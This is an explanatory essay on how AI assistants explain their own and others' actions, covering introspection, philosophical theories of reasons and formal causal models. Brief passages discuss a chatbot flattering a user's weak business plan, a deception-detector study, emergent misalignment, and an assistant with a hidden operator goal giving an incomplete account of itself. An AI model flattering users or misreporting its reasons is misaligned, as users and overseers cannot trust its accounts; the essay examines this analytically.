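# Self-explanation and others-explanation in AI systems: introspection, theory of mind and reasons for action

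## What is the difference between explaining oneself and explaining someone else?

An agent, whether a person or a computer program, gives a self-explanation when it accounts for its own action, belief or intention, and an others-explanation when it accounts for another agent's. *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication* (Lorini, 2024) distinguishes the two in conversational agents and claims that they require different abilities, with others-explanation requiring a theory of the other agent's mind and self-explanation requiring introspection. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether this holds for people. Researchers can now also test it on language models, which produce reasons for their answers when asked.

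In Lorini's example, Ann has an assistant program, Rob, whose goal is to get her to cycle to work instead of driving. From a record of the days she cycled and the days she drove, Rob can work out that she prefers cycling as long as it is not raining and not too hot. So Rob tells her that the temperature outside is not too high. When Ann asks why it told her that, Rob can sincerely answer that it wants her to cycle, but to do so it has to introspect its own goal.

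Now suppose Ann asks Rob why she drove yesterday. Lorini does not pose this question, but the account makes it fairly clear how Rob would have to answer it. Rob cannot look up what Ann was thinking, so it has to work from her past choices, yesterday's weather, and Lorini's two explicit assumptions that her preferences are stable and that she is rational enough to choose in line with them. If yesterday was hot, Rob can infer that she drove because of the heat. If it was mild and dry, Rob must either revise its picture of her or guess at something it never observed, such as a heavy bag.

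Lorini proposes that designers write the agent's goals, and its beliefs about the person it talks to, in a formal logical language. Saying that Rob "wants" something then means that the program lists it as a goal, which other parts of the program can read. Introspecting a goal may just mean looking up that entry.

The claim is that others-explanation relies on a theory of the interlocutor's mind, while self-explanation presupposes metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and introspection. Explaining an action, belief or intention usually means citing the agent's reasons, the beliefs and desires in the light of which it acted, so an explainer needs some way of identifying those reasons. It has to infer another agent's reasons because they are hidden, but it can supposedly access its own through introspection. "Presupposes" is a strong word. Taken literally, it means that a system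 without introspection cannot explain itself at all and can at best produce something that sounds like a self-explanation. Evidence against this strong claim would not refute the weaker view that introspection merely makes self-explanations better.

### Whose mind, and for which listener

In Lorini's description of others-explanation, the agent explains a person's behaviour to that same person. This is natural for an assistant with one user, but it conflates the question of whose mind the explanation is about with the question of who has to understand it.

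In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) call the one who gives an explanation the explainer, the one who receives it the explainee, and what needs explaining the explanandum. When Ann asks about the temperature message, Rob is the explainer, Ann is the explainee, and the explanandum is Rob's having sent the message. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2018) says that an explainer may explain its own decisions or another agent's. He also separates the cognitive process of finding an event's causes and selecting some of them from the social process of passing that knowledge to someone else. Lorini's contrast between introspection and theory of mind concerns the cognitive process. The social process involves a listener whether the explainer is explaining itself or someone else.

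Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others or to oneself. With that in hand, the cases for Rob look like this, if Lorini is right about what self-explanation needs:

| Rob explains | To whom | What Rob must know of itself | Whose mind Rob must model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Rob mentioned the temperature | Ann | Its own goal | Ann's, as listener |
| Why Ann drove | Ann | Nothing | Ann's, both as the driver and as listener |
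| Why Ann drove | A colleague of Ann's | Nothing | Ann's, as the driver; the colleague's, as listener |
| Why Rob mentioned the temperature | Rob itself | Its own goal | Nobody else's |

Rob needs more than introspection to explain itself to Ann. "I want you to use the bike" answers her question if she did not know Rob had that goal. If she knew about the goal but was puzzled about what the temperature had to do with it, the same answer is true but gives her no new information, and Rob should have said that she tends to drive when it is hot. To choose between the two answers, Rob has to estimate what Ann already believes. In describing a self-explaining system, *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) treats an explanation as information that, once the addressee adds it to what they already believe, lets them account for something they could not account for before. Miller similarly holds that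 an agent needs a model of itself to explain its behaviour, and a theory of mind as well to explain it to somebody.

Rob's self-explanation also involves Ann's mind in a less obvious way. Rob picked that message because it believed that she minds the heat, and perhaps that she already knew it was not raining. A full account of Rob's reasons would have to mention those beliefs, so even the purest self-explanation in the example is partly a report of Rob's theory of Ann's mind. Rob can know that it holds this theory without the theory being correct. For example, it could be wrong that Ann dislikes heat but right that this belief led it to send the message.

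The case where Rob explains Ann to Ann is odd in another way, because Ann may know more about why she decided to drive than Rob does. She can correct Rob, but she can also defer to it when she should not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a human example in which Kate forms a false belief about her own attitude because she trusts her therapist, who mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother.

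To explain one person to another, the explainer has to keep track of what both of them believe. Shvo and colleagues describe three housemates, Mary, Bob and Tom, whose floor is wet because rain came through a hole in the roof. Bob asks Mary why Tom does not know about the wet floor. Mary can answer that Tom thinks there is no hole, but this explanation works only if Bob already believes that Tom knows it rained. Otherwise, Bob might think Tom does not know about the floor because he slept through the rain. Mary therefore needs to consider both what Tom believes and what Bob thinks Tom believes.

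The listener stops being a separate problem only when Rob explains itself to itself. Shvo and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents hold the same beliefs and would revise them in the same way, whatever explains a fact to one also explains it to the other, so the explainer doesn't need to reason about how the listener differs. Lorini suggests using the introspection behind self-explanation to help a system detect its own hallucinations, the cases where it treats something false as established.

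### Introspection and privileged access

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a means of learning about one's own current, or very recently past, mental states or processes. Someone who finds out that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has learned about her own mind, but few philosophers would call this introspection, because a bystander could have learned it the same way. Most would require at least a process that produces judgments only about one's own mind, in the present or very recent past. Philosophers still disagree about whether the process must also be direct, take effort, or detect a state that was already there. A workable definition for both people and programs is coming to know one's own internal states by a route that depends on those states and not only on outside evidence.

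The restriction to the present matters for self-explanation because people mostly ask for reasons after the fact. If Ann asks a minute after the message, Rob's goal is presumably still in place and Rob can report it. If she asks about a message from last month, introspecting now is not enough, and Rob needs a memory or a log of what its goal was then. A self-explanation also claims both that Rob had a certain goal and that this goal caused the message, and Rob can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Rob might correctly identify its goal of getting Ann onto her bike, for example, while the message could have come from a default setting that sends a weather report every morning.

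Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special position people are supposed to have in knowing their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the idea into two claims: that knowledge of one's own mental states is especially secure, and that people sometimes get it by a method available only to themselves. Hunger is a typical example. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) notes that you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on your face, your words or some physiological measurement. Privileged access does not require infallibility, and few philosophers today think people are infallible about all their mental states.

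For machines, the difference lies mostly in method, and researchers have had to say more precisely who the outsider is and what the outsider may look at. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) offers a counterexample to a looser definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, which counts an accurate report of an internal state as introspection if the state helped cause the report. In the example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes her, shows her the thermometer and asks whether she has a fever. She answers correctly, and her bodily state caused her answer by way of the thermometer, but anybody in the room could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore requires a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same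 amount of computation or less.

Understanding that comparison requires some idea of what a language model's internal states are. A language model is a program that uses billions of numbers, set during training, to compute which piece of text should come next after the text so far. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes long lists of further numbers, called internal activations, which do not appear in the reply. Researchers can record and alter these activations, but none is labelled as a goal.

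*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that older rule-based programs, such as the 1970s medical system MYCIN, could display the rule they had run. A language model has no such rule to display. The hope is that its activations still carry information about beliefs or intermediate plans, and that the model can learn to put this information into words.

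Aoki and colleagues offer a strict test for such cases. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states, but an observer who sees only its input and output texts cannot. This observer is weaker than Song and colleagues' observer, who can also measure the model's activations, though the computation this takes is counted against them. The comparison with an observer who sees only the texts is more useful for judging explanations, because it tests whether the model's own account adds anything to what someone else could learn by reading the whole conversation.

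### Theory of mind turned on oneself

Lorini's distinction looks less secure given how broad theory of mind is. Lorini ties it to the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's term for viewing behaviour in terms of mental properties, and adds that people take this stance towards their own behaviour as well as other people's. Shvo and colleagues also count attributing mental states to oneself as part of theory of mind. If so, a self-explanation might not need anything more than theory of mind. Rob could reread the conversation, recall that it is the kind of program that promotes cycling, and infer the goal that makes best sense of its message, just as Ann's colleague could from the same transcript.

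Some engineers have tried to build agents roughly like this. *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (2024) bases the explanations of an interactive agent called VERA on what it calls the agent's theory of its own mind, a structured model of the agent's tasks, methods and knowledge. Miller had earlier recommended that an agent keep a separate model of its own decision-making for explanation, even if that model only approximates the real process. Such a model may produce good explanations, but an outsider with a copy of it could give the same ones, and they will be wrong wherever the model departs from what the program actually did.

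Some philosophers and psychologists think people come to know many of their own attitudes by interpreting themselves with the same skills they use to interpret others.

This is hard to settle because looking inward and interpreting oneself usually produce the same explanation. They give different explanations only when the public evidence is misleading about the internal state. Suppose Rob's operator had secretly given it a different goal, such as freeing up spaces in the company car park. The colleague reading the transcript would probably still say that Rob cares about the environment, and Rob would sincerely say so too if it interpreted itself from the transcript. If Rob had access to its actual goal, it would mention the car park.

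Even an answer about the car park would not quite prove introspection. Rob might have found a private note from the operator describing its goal and repeated it, without examining how it composed the message. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) therefore requires second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the system must process its own states as its own, not merely use them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model that is good at modelling itself from one that introspects.

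In 2024 Lorini wrote that introspection was completely absent from dialogue systems based on language models. That now looks slightly too strong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, and Barez and colleagues conclude that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. So when a language model gives its reasons, it is still quite possible that it is doing what Ann's colleague does with the transcript, and that its self-explanation is an others-explanation applied to itself.

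## What makes something an agent's reason for acting?

If Ann drove because of the heat, Rob is right to cite the heat and wrong to cite a heavy bag. This assumes there is a fact about which reason she acted on. Philosophers disagree about what sort of fact this is, and their answers differ in how badly they allow an agent to be wrong about itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, the ones for which somebody acts. Both differ from mere causes. Suppose Ann misread yesterday's forecast and drove instead of cycling because she thought it would be hot. The day was mild, but the cycle path had flooded overnight, which she didn't know. A car advert at breakfast had also put her in the mood for driving, though she never gave it a thought. The flood was a normative reason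 to drive, but it played no part in her decision. Her motivating reason was that it would be hot, which was false. The advert was a mere cause, since it neither counted in favour of driving nor figured in her thinking. An assistant that cited the flood to make Ann look sensible would justify her drive without explaining why she drove.

False beliefs complicate this picture. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. The Encyclopedia distinguishes what motivates him, her supposed infidelity, from what explains the killing, the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. Many philosophers used to call the belief itself the reason, which is convenient for programs that store beliefs as entries, but the Encyclopedia reports that this is now a minority view. The main objection is that people deciding what to do mostly think about the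 world, as Othello thinks about what Desdemona has done, rather than about their own beliefs. If so, he can give his reason by saying that she was unfaithful, and arguably needs to examine his own mind only to give the more careful answer that he *thought* she was. This casts some doubt on the idea that giving one's reasons always requires introspection.

### Davidson and the word "because"

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" defended the view that reasons are causes against several philosophers who had recently denied it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, breaks the theory into two claims. One is that an agent's reason consists of a "pro-attitude" towards actions of a certain kind (wanting them, enjoying them, thinking them a duty) and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. The other is that this pair, which Davidson called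 the primary reason, causes the action. Together they give a necessary condition:

> If an agent does A for a reason, then for some property F, the agent has a pro-attitude towards actions that are F and believes that doing A is F, and this attitude and belief cause the agent to do A.

In Ann's case, A is driving and F is avoiding the heat.

Davidson supported the first claim with examples. In one, someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and, without the person knowing it, alerts a burglar. This is one action under several descriptions. The person's wish for light explains the action when it is described as turning on the light, but not when it is described as alerting the burglar. Similarly, suppose the ping of Rob's temperature message wakes Ann's baby. Rob has a reason for telling Ann the temperature but none for waking the baby, although it did both by sending one message.

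The argument for the second claim starts from the fact that people often have more reasons than they act on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone could vacuum early in the morning because there will be no time later, or because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may have both reasons but act on only one. Both make the vacuuming look reasonable from her point of view, so we can't use that to tell which one she acted on. Davidson held that she acted on the one that caused her to vacuum. As Speaks notes, this is mainly an argument that no other account of the "because" in such explanations is available. Some of Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by redescribing it or fitting it into a pattern, but both reasons for vacuuming do that equally well.

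I don't expect engineers to find this controversial. If Rob also had the goal of keeping Ann using the app, and only that goal triggered the temperature message, Rob would be wrong to give its goal of getting her to cycle as its reason for sending the message.

A desire and belief are not an agent's reason for acting just because they cause the action. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, yet he does not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. It shows that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

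Requiring events to follow the agent's plan deals with some cases. If a gunman misses but his shot stampedes wild pigs that trample the intended victim, the death did not come about as he planned. But this requirement doesn't help with the climber, whose hand opens directly, with no intermediate steps for a plan to describe. For simple movements like this, Speaks mentions the proposal that the attitudes must keep guiding the movement as it happens. This looks promising, because someone who lets go on purpose would tighten his grip again if he saw that letting go put him in danger, whereas the nervous climber might be unable to. Still, "guiding" also needs explaining, and Speaks asks whether Davidson's "because" ends up as mysterious as his opponents'.

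Software can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the text of Rob's goal is too long for the memory reserved for it, and the resulting error triggers a stock weather message. The goal caused the message and the message happens to serve the goal, but Rob did not send it for that reason. So even if deleting the goal made the message disappear, that would not quite prove that Rob acted on the goal.

### Reasons that make sense of an action

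Elizabeth Anscombe, Davidson's most important opponent, defined intentional actions in *Intention* (1957) as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, lists three ways the question can fail to apply: the agent did not know she was doing the thing, the movement was involuntary, or the answer gives only evidence or a cause. If Ann says she will cycle tomorrow "because I nearly always do on Tuesdays", she is giving evidence for a prediction, whereas "because it will be cool" would be a reason.

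Anscombe's best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each description answers "Why?" about the one before. A causal theorist would say that his desire to poison them caused his arm to move. On Singh's reading of Anscombe, the man's understanding of his pumping as a way to poison them makes it true that he is pumping for that purpose. This understanding is part of the action, so it cannot be a separate event that causes the action. The climber poses no problem for this view, because he never understood the loosening of his grip as a means to anything. Anscombe thought that no causal link could make it true that someone acted for the sake of an end, since we could find the link and still ask whether they did.

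Georg Henrik von Wright reached a similar conclusion in 1971 from the structure of practical inference, reasoning that ends in action. Raatikainen, in *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, gives von Wright's basic pattern, called the practical syllogism, roughly as follows:

> X intends to bring about P.
> X considers that she cannot bring about P unless she does A.
> Therefore, X sets herself to do A.

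If Ann intends to arrive without getting overheated and thinks she can do so only by driving, it makes sense that she gets into the car. Von Wright argued that her intention and belief are too closely tied to her action to be its causes. A cause must be logically independent of its effect, he held, but we can verify that she has set herself to drive only by establishing what she intends and believes, and we can verify her intention and belief only through what she sets herself to do. He also thought that every causal explanation needs a general law, and that no law connects intentions with actions.

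Both arguments look weaker now than they once did. Davidson answered the first by arguing that causes connect events, however we describe them. Radiation causes radiation sickness, even though the name of the illness already mentions the cause. As for laws, Raatikainen points out that philosophers of science have largely stopped requiring them. A king's false belief that his neighbour is planning an invasion can cause a war simply because he would not have declared war without it. Formal definitions of cause build on counterfactuals of this kind.

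Anscombe's positive account is harder to dismiss. It holds that an agent's reasons lie in how she understands her action, which implies that she can hardly be mistaken about them. Singh says that for Anscombe, when someone doesn't know why he did something, there may be a hidden cause, but there is no hidden reason for psychoanalysis to uncover. Davidson disagreed. Someone who poisons a suffering man may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which desire led to the poisoning. Singh expects many readers to resist Anscombe on this point, and I think they should, at least for machines. Testing whether the reason a system states is the one that produced its behaviour assumes that reasons are causes and that the system can be wrong about them.

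Davidson's view, however, leaves it unclear how people usually know their reasons without gathering evidence. Speaks objects that Davidson argued only that such knowledge is compatible with reasons being causes, which does not explain how anyone comes by it. Anscombe considered an introspective explanation of intention useless and offered an alternative. In an example from *Intention*, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his basket, he may have bought the wrong things, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list. An agent's statement of what it is doing might be like the man's list, and an observer's like the detective's. Self-explanation would then differ from others-explanation without any inner observation, because the agent would know what it is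 doing by having decided to do it.

### How people sort explanations

Lorini cites von Wright and the psychologist Bertram Malle for the idea that explanations of actions refer to reasons. In *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), Malle observed that people explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping, by citing causes, but use three kinds of explanation for intentional actions. A reason explanation cites what the agent had in mind in deciding to act. A causal-history explanation cites the background to those reasons, such as the agent's upbringing or personality, whether or not the agent was aware of it. An enabling-factor explanation cites what allowed the agent to carry out the action, taking the intention for granted. Malle further divided reasons into beliefs, desires and valuings. A valuing is a liking, dislike or preference, such as enjoying a bike ride, and it can explain an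 action without any further aim.

| Kind of explanation | Why did Ann cycle to work? |
|---|---|
| Reason: belief | She thought it would stay dry |
| Reason: desire | She wanted to save money |
| Reason: valuing | She likes cycling |
| Causal history | She grew up in a town where everybody cycles |
| Enabling factor | The shop had just repaired her bike |

People use these kinds of explanation in different proportions for their own behaviour and for other people's. The scheme is useful for machines because some of these kinds apply to a system even if it has no reasons. "It was trained on millions of polite conversations" is a causal-history explanation of a chatbot's politeness, and "it has access to a calculator" is an enabling factor. An engineer can give either explanation, and so can the chatbot if somebody has told it. The dispute about self-explanation concerns the first three rows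 of the table.

People readily explain machines' behaviour in these ways too. Maartje de Graaf and Malle found in 2019 that people use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, though in somewhat different proportions. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reported two studies of self-driving cars in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. In the first, 54 people watched short clips from 14 driving scenarios and explained one vehicle's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 382 other people rated the explanations. Participants mentioned mental states just as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers. The raters preferred explanations that cited purposes to counterfactual ones, which describe how a change in the situation would have changed the car's behaviour. How strongly an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose was the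 best predictor of how good and how trustworthy the raters found it.

The researchers asked the first group for particular types of explanation, so the study is better evidence about what people like to hear than about what they would say unprompted. It also conflicts with earlier research on a simple program that only judged whether somebody had drunk too much to drive. People found counterfactual explanations of that program more satisfying than causal ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a more complex system, such as a self-driving car, as an agent, and then want to know what it was trying to do. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" is true, but it leaves out that the car stopped to avoid hitting them.

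None of this shows whether the car has purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues note that adults sometimes explain even inanimate processes in terms of purposes, for example when they are short of time.

### Does a language model have reasons to report?

Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour by working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and assuming that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, you can often predict a chess program's next move without reading its code by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

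Dennett's view might seem to count too many things as agents, including a thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. But talk of wanting adds nothing here, because a description of the thermostat's switch predicts its behaviour just as easily. The case for such talk is better when nobody can predict a system as well in other terms. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) is slightly more cautious than Dennett. It treats the usefulness of regarding AI systems as agents, and perhaps the impossibility of explaining them otherwise, as good evidence that they really are agents. It defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states, and argues that many AI systems have both.

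Lorini took a very different position in 2024, granting that ChatGPT exchanges information in a meaningful way but denying that it does so purposively, because it has no goal guiding its decisions and no expectations about how its words will affect the listener's mind. If Lorini is right, chatbots' self-explanations have a worse problem than a lack of introspection, because even a perfectly introspective chatbot would find no goal behind its answer.

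Lorini asserts this more than argues for it. In the surrounding discussion, Lorini holds that designers should want a system whose goals they can specify from the top down. ChatGPT didn't have goals in that sense, but a system might have goals that no designer wrote down, as people presumably do. The claim also fits some systems, such as language agents, less well than others. These programs combine a language model with records, written in ordinary language, of what the agent believes and is trying to do. The records work much like Rob's list of goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main philosophical theories of belief and desire and concludes that a wide range of them imply that language agents can have both. These include theories that require an inner representation playing the right role and theories that look only at dispositions to think and behave in certain ways. The main exception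 is psychofunctionalism, the view that the inner workings have to resemble those that psychology finds in humans.

*AI and World Models* (2026) warns that people instinctively take the intentional stance towards anything that can converse, and denies that a language model contains any beliefs. The warning is fair, and it is a good reason not to treat the self-driving car study as evidence about cars. But an unreliable instinct doesn't show that the attributions are false, and careful testing could still find that some of them predict behaviour well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that even if this is true, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally, so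 the argument cannot establish that the model has a mind. The paper finds no strong evidence of genuine agency in language models. Dennett would ask what "genuine" adds once attributing agency predicts behaviour well, and I doubt that more data about language models would settle that disagreement.

A more practical problem is that several sets of reasons may predict the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. When a dog sneaks towards unattended food, we can be confident that it wants the food, so we can infer from its actions what it believes about who is watching. With a language model, we are unsure both what it believes and what, if anything, it wants. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a weak business plan is excellent. It might believe the plan is excellent and want to be accurate, or believe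 the plan is poor and want to please. The paper adds that in pure conversation a model's actions are its utterances, so an observer can't compare what it says with what it does. There may even be no fact about which attribution is correct, in which case neither an outsider nor the model itself, even by introspection, could give the right explanation.

For judging explanations, though, a system may not need beliefs and desires in the full human sense. Davidson's argument requires an internal state that represents some outcome and steers the output towards it, adapting if circumstances change. A chatbot with such a state could be right or wrong about it when explaining why it praised the plan. Researchers can investigate whether a given model has one by altering its internal states and watching what changes.

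### The actor and the character

An actor playing Othello who is asked why he is strangling Desdemona could answer, in character, that she was unfaithful. That is Othello's reason, but the actor is doing it because the play calls for it. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot's behaviour as similar role-play. A chatbot that says "I suggested the cheaper flight because I care about your budget" may be giving a helpful character's reason, which may be right for the character without being what drives the model.

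The helpful assistant that users normally meet is one of these characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined this default persona by giving models other roles and by "steering" them, or altering their internal activations to push them away from the assistant. When the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the role of an engineer and asked whether it was a language model, it answered that it was, but also an engineer. After steering, it denied being a language model. So a change that the user cannot see can alter even what "I" refers to in a model's self-explanation, or at least how the model describes itself.

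If a model is only playing a part, its character should be able to believe something that the model does not. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model. They had the models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin, and collected false statements that each character would have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. To estimate what the model itself "believed", they trained a simple statistical classifier, called a truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

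When instructed to play a character, Llama gave the character's identity every time, but the prompt barely changed how the model represented the truth. Even further training on 300 in-character answers per character raised the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05 on the scale, and the model stood by such a belief only 14% of the time when a challenger asked whether it was sure. A more intensive method trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and on self-descriptions in that character's voice. It raised the score by 0.12, and the model stood firm 62% of the time. The comparison model had emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful behaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples. Its score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it stood firm 56% of the time across a wider set of statements.

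This is decent evidence that a character's beliefs can differ from the model's, with two qualifications. As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may be measuring something close to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. And developers train the default assistant far more thoroughly than anyone trains a model to be Darwin, so the assistant's beliefs may well be closer to the model's. The results also count against judging beliefs by behaviour alone, since two models defended falsehoods about equally often while their internal scores changed by quite different amounts.

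On Davidson's account, a reason combines a belief with a desire, but Sturgeon and colleagues did not test desires. *ANIMASK* (2026) comes closer to testing them by looking at choices. It turned 40 books and scripts into simulated story worlds, had six language models play the characters, and compared what each character did at 3,846 decision points with what the same model did without the character. In about three out of four choices, the character would have accepted the model's default. Where the two diverged, the model was more cautious than the character. The simulated stories also became flatter and cooler than the originals.

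A model playing Iago, who deceives Othello, might have him say nothing at a crucial moment. Asked why, the model could say that Iago is biding his time, which is a plausible reason for Iago. But if the model would have held back whichever villain it was playing, its own caution explains the silence better than Iago's cunning does. That caution need not be a reason, since a disposition produced by training may be only causal history in Malle's sense. To explain the choice correctly, the model would have to know about its own caution, which isn't in the script.

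## How can a logic say that an agent acted for a reason?

For Lorini, an explanation begins as the explainer's belief that one fact is true because of another. To write down such a belief for Rob, a designer needs a formal language with a belief operator, where Bel(Rob, p) means that Rob believes p, and a goal operator, where Goal(Rob, p) means that Rob wants p to be true. The language also needs a way to write "because". Its operators must nest, since Rob's explanation of why Ann drove is his belief about her goal.

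Logicians have had belief and goal operators for decades. They usually define them through possible states of the world, so that Rob believes p if p is true in every state that Rob considers possible, but the number of states can be too large to handle. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, put the number at about 5.5 × 10^23 for a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of 50. They instead give each agent a belief base, which is a list of the formulas it explicitly believes, and count a state as possible for the agent if everything on the list is true there. Desires go on the same list. Rob wants Ann to cycle if Rob's list contains "if Ann cycles, Rob gets a reward". This makes desires a kind of belief, which philosophers in the tradition of David Hume reject, but it means only one kind of entry has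 to be stored. An entry on Rob's list can also mention the entries on Ann's.

### Causes written as equations

Most formal work on "because" now builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of actual causes, which are the causes of particular events. For example, "the faulty brakes caused this accident" names an actual cause, unlike the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer". Halpern restates and revises the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

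The definition works on a model made of variables and of equations that fix the value of one variable from the values of others. For Rob, take three variables that can each be 1 (true) or 0 (false):

> G: Rob wants Ann to cycle.
> B: Rob believes that hearing the temperature will move her to cycle.
> A: Rob tells her the temperature.
>
> A = G and B

Factors outside the model determine the values of G and B. Here both are 1, so A is 1. In this equation, G and B affect A, but A does not affect them. If an engineer deletes Rob's goal, A becomes 0, but if she blocks the message, Rob keeps its goal. Each of these changes is an intervention, which sets one variable directly and leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged.

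X is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

> AC1: X and the outcome both happened.
> AC2: A different value of X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held fixed.
> AC3: No smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire whenever dropping the cigarette did. The versions of the definition differ only in AC2, the main condition, and they all agree in Rob's simple model. Setting G to 0 makes A 0, so Rob's goal is a cause of the message, and its belief is a cause by the same test. This fits Davidson's view that a reason is a desire and a belief that together cause the action.

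### When Rob has two sufficient grounds

Suppose that Ann had also asked for the weather (Q), and that Rob always answers such requests:

> A = (G and B) or Q

All of these are true. Setting G to 0 no longer stops the message, because Ann asked for it. Setting Q to 0 doesn't stop it either, because Rob wants her to cycle. If a cause had to be something without which the outcome would not have happened, neither G nor Q would count as one.

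The original definition avoids this by allowing AC2 to be tested in situations that did not occur. If Ann had not asked (Q = 0), whether the message was sent would depend on whether Rob had the goal. As a safeguard, the definition also requires that having the goal still be enough for the message in this imagined situation, even if variables outside the imagined change take their actual values. The goal meets this requirement, so G is a cause, and B and Q are causes by similar reasoning.

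Halpern and Pearl tightened the safeguard in 2005 because of cases like this one. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man shoots him. The first man loads the gun, the second never fires it, and the third shoots the prisoner dead. The original definition counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of the death, but the 2005 version does not. Both versions give the same results for Rob's message.

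Halpern's modified definition is stricter because it lets us freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. Q was actually 1, and with Q frozen there, changing G would not have prevented the message, so G alone is not a cause. Changing G and Q together would have prevented the message, and changing either alone would not, so the combination "G and Q" is a cause. "B and Q" is another. Halpern calls G a part of a cause.

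If Rob answers "because I want you to cycle", it gives a cause under the original definition but only part of one under the modified definition. Either way, the answer is incomplete and could mislead Ann. She would naturally take it to mean that Rob would have kept quiet without this goal. But if she got tired of being nudged, switched the goal off and asked about the weather again, she would get the same message.

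This model cannot yet express Davidson's case of someone who has two reasons for vacuuming early but acts on only one. Halpern discusses an example with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. A model with variables only for the two throws does not distinguish Suzy from Billy, but adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle does. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way does not make Billy's throw a cause.

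A programmer could write Rob the same way, so that it answers requests first and runs its cycling routine only if no reply has gone out. Ann's request then caused the message, and Rob's goal was not even part of a cause, although it would have produced the same message a moment later. Or the programmer could write a separate routine for cases where both grounds are present. If we hold fixed that neither single-ground routine ran, nothing would have sent the message without the goal, so the goal is a cause in its own right, even on the modified definition.

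| How Rob's program works | Is its goal a cause? (2001 and 2005 definitions) | Is its goal a cause? (modified definition) |
|---|---|---|
| A single test sends the message if either ground holds | Yes | Only part of one |
| It answers requests first and skips the cycling routine if it has replied | No | No |
| It has a separate routine for when both grounds hold | Yes | Yes |

The transcript could be identical in all three cases. Ann's colleague might know everything about Rob's goals and still be unable to tell from the transcript whether Rob acted on this one. Rob could tell only if it could find out which routine had run. Introspecting its goal, which is all Lorini's example requires, would not be enough.

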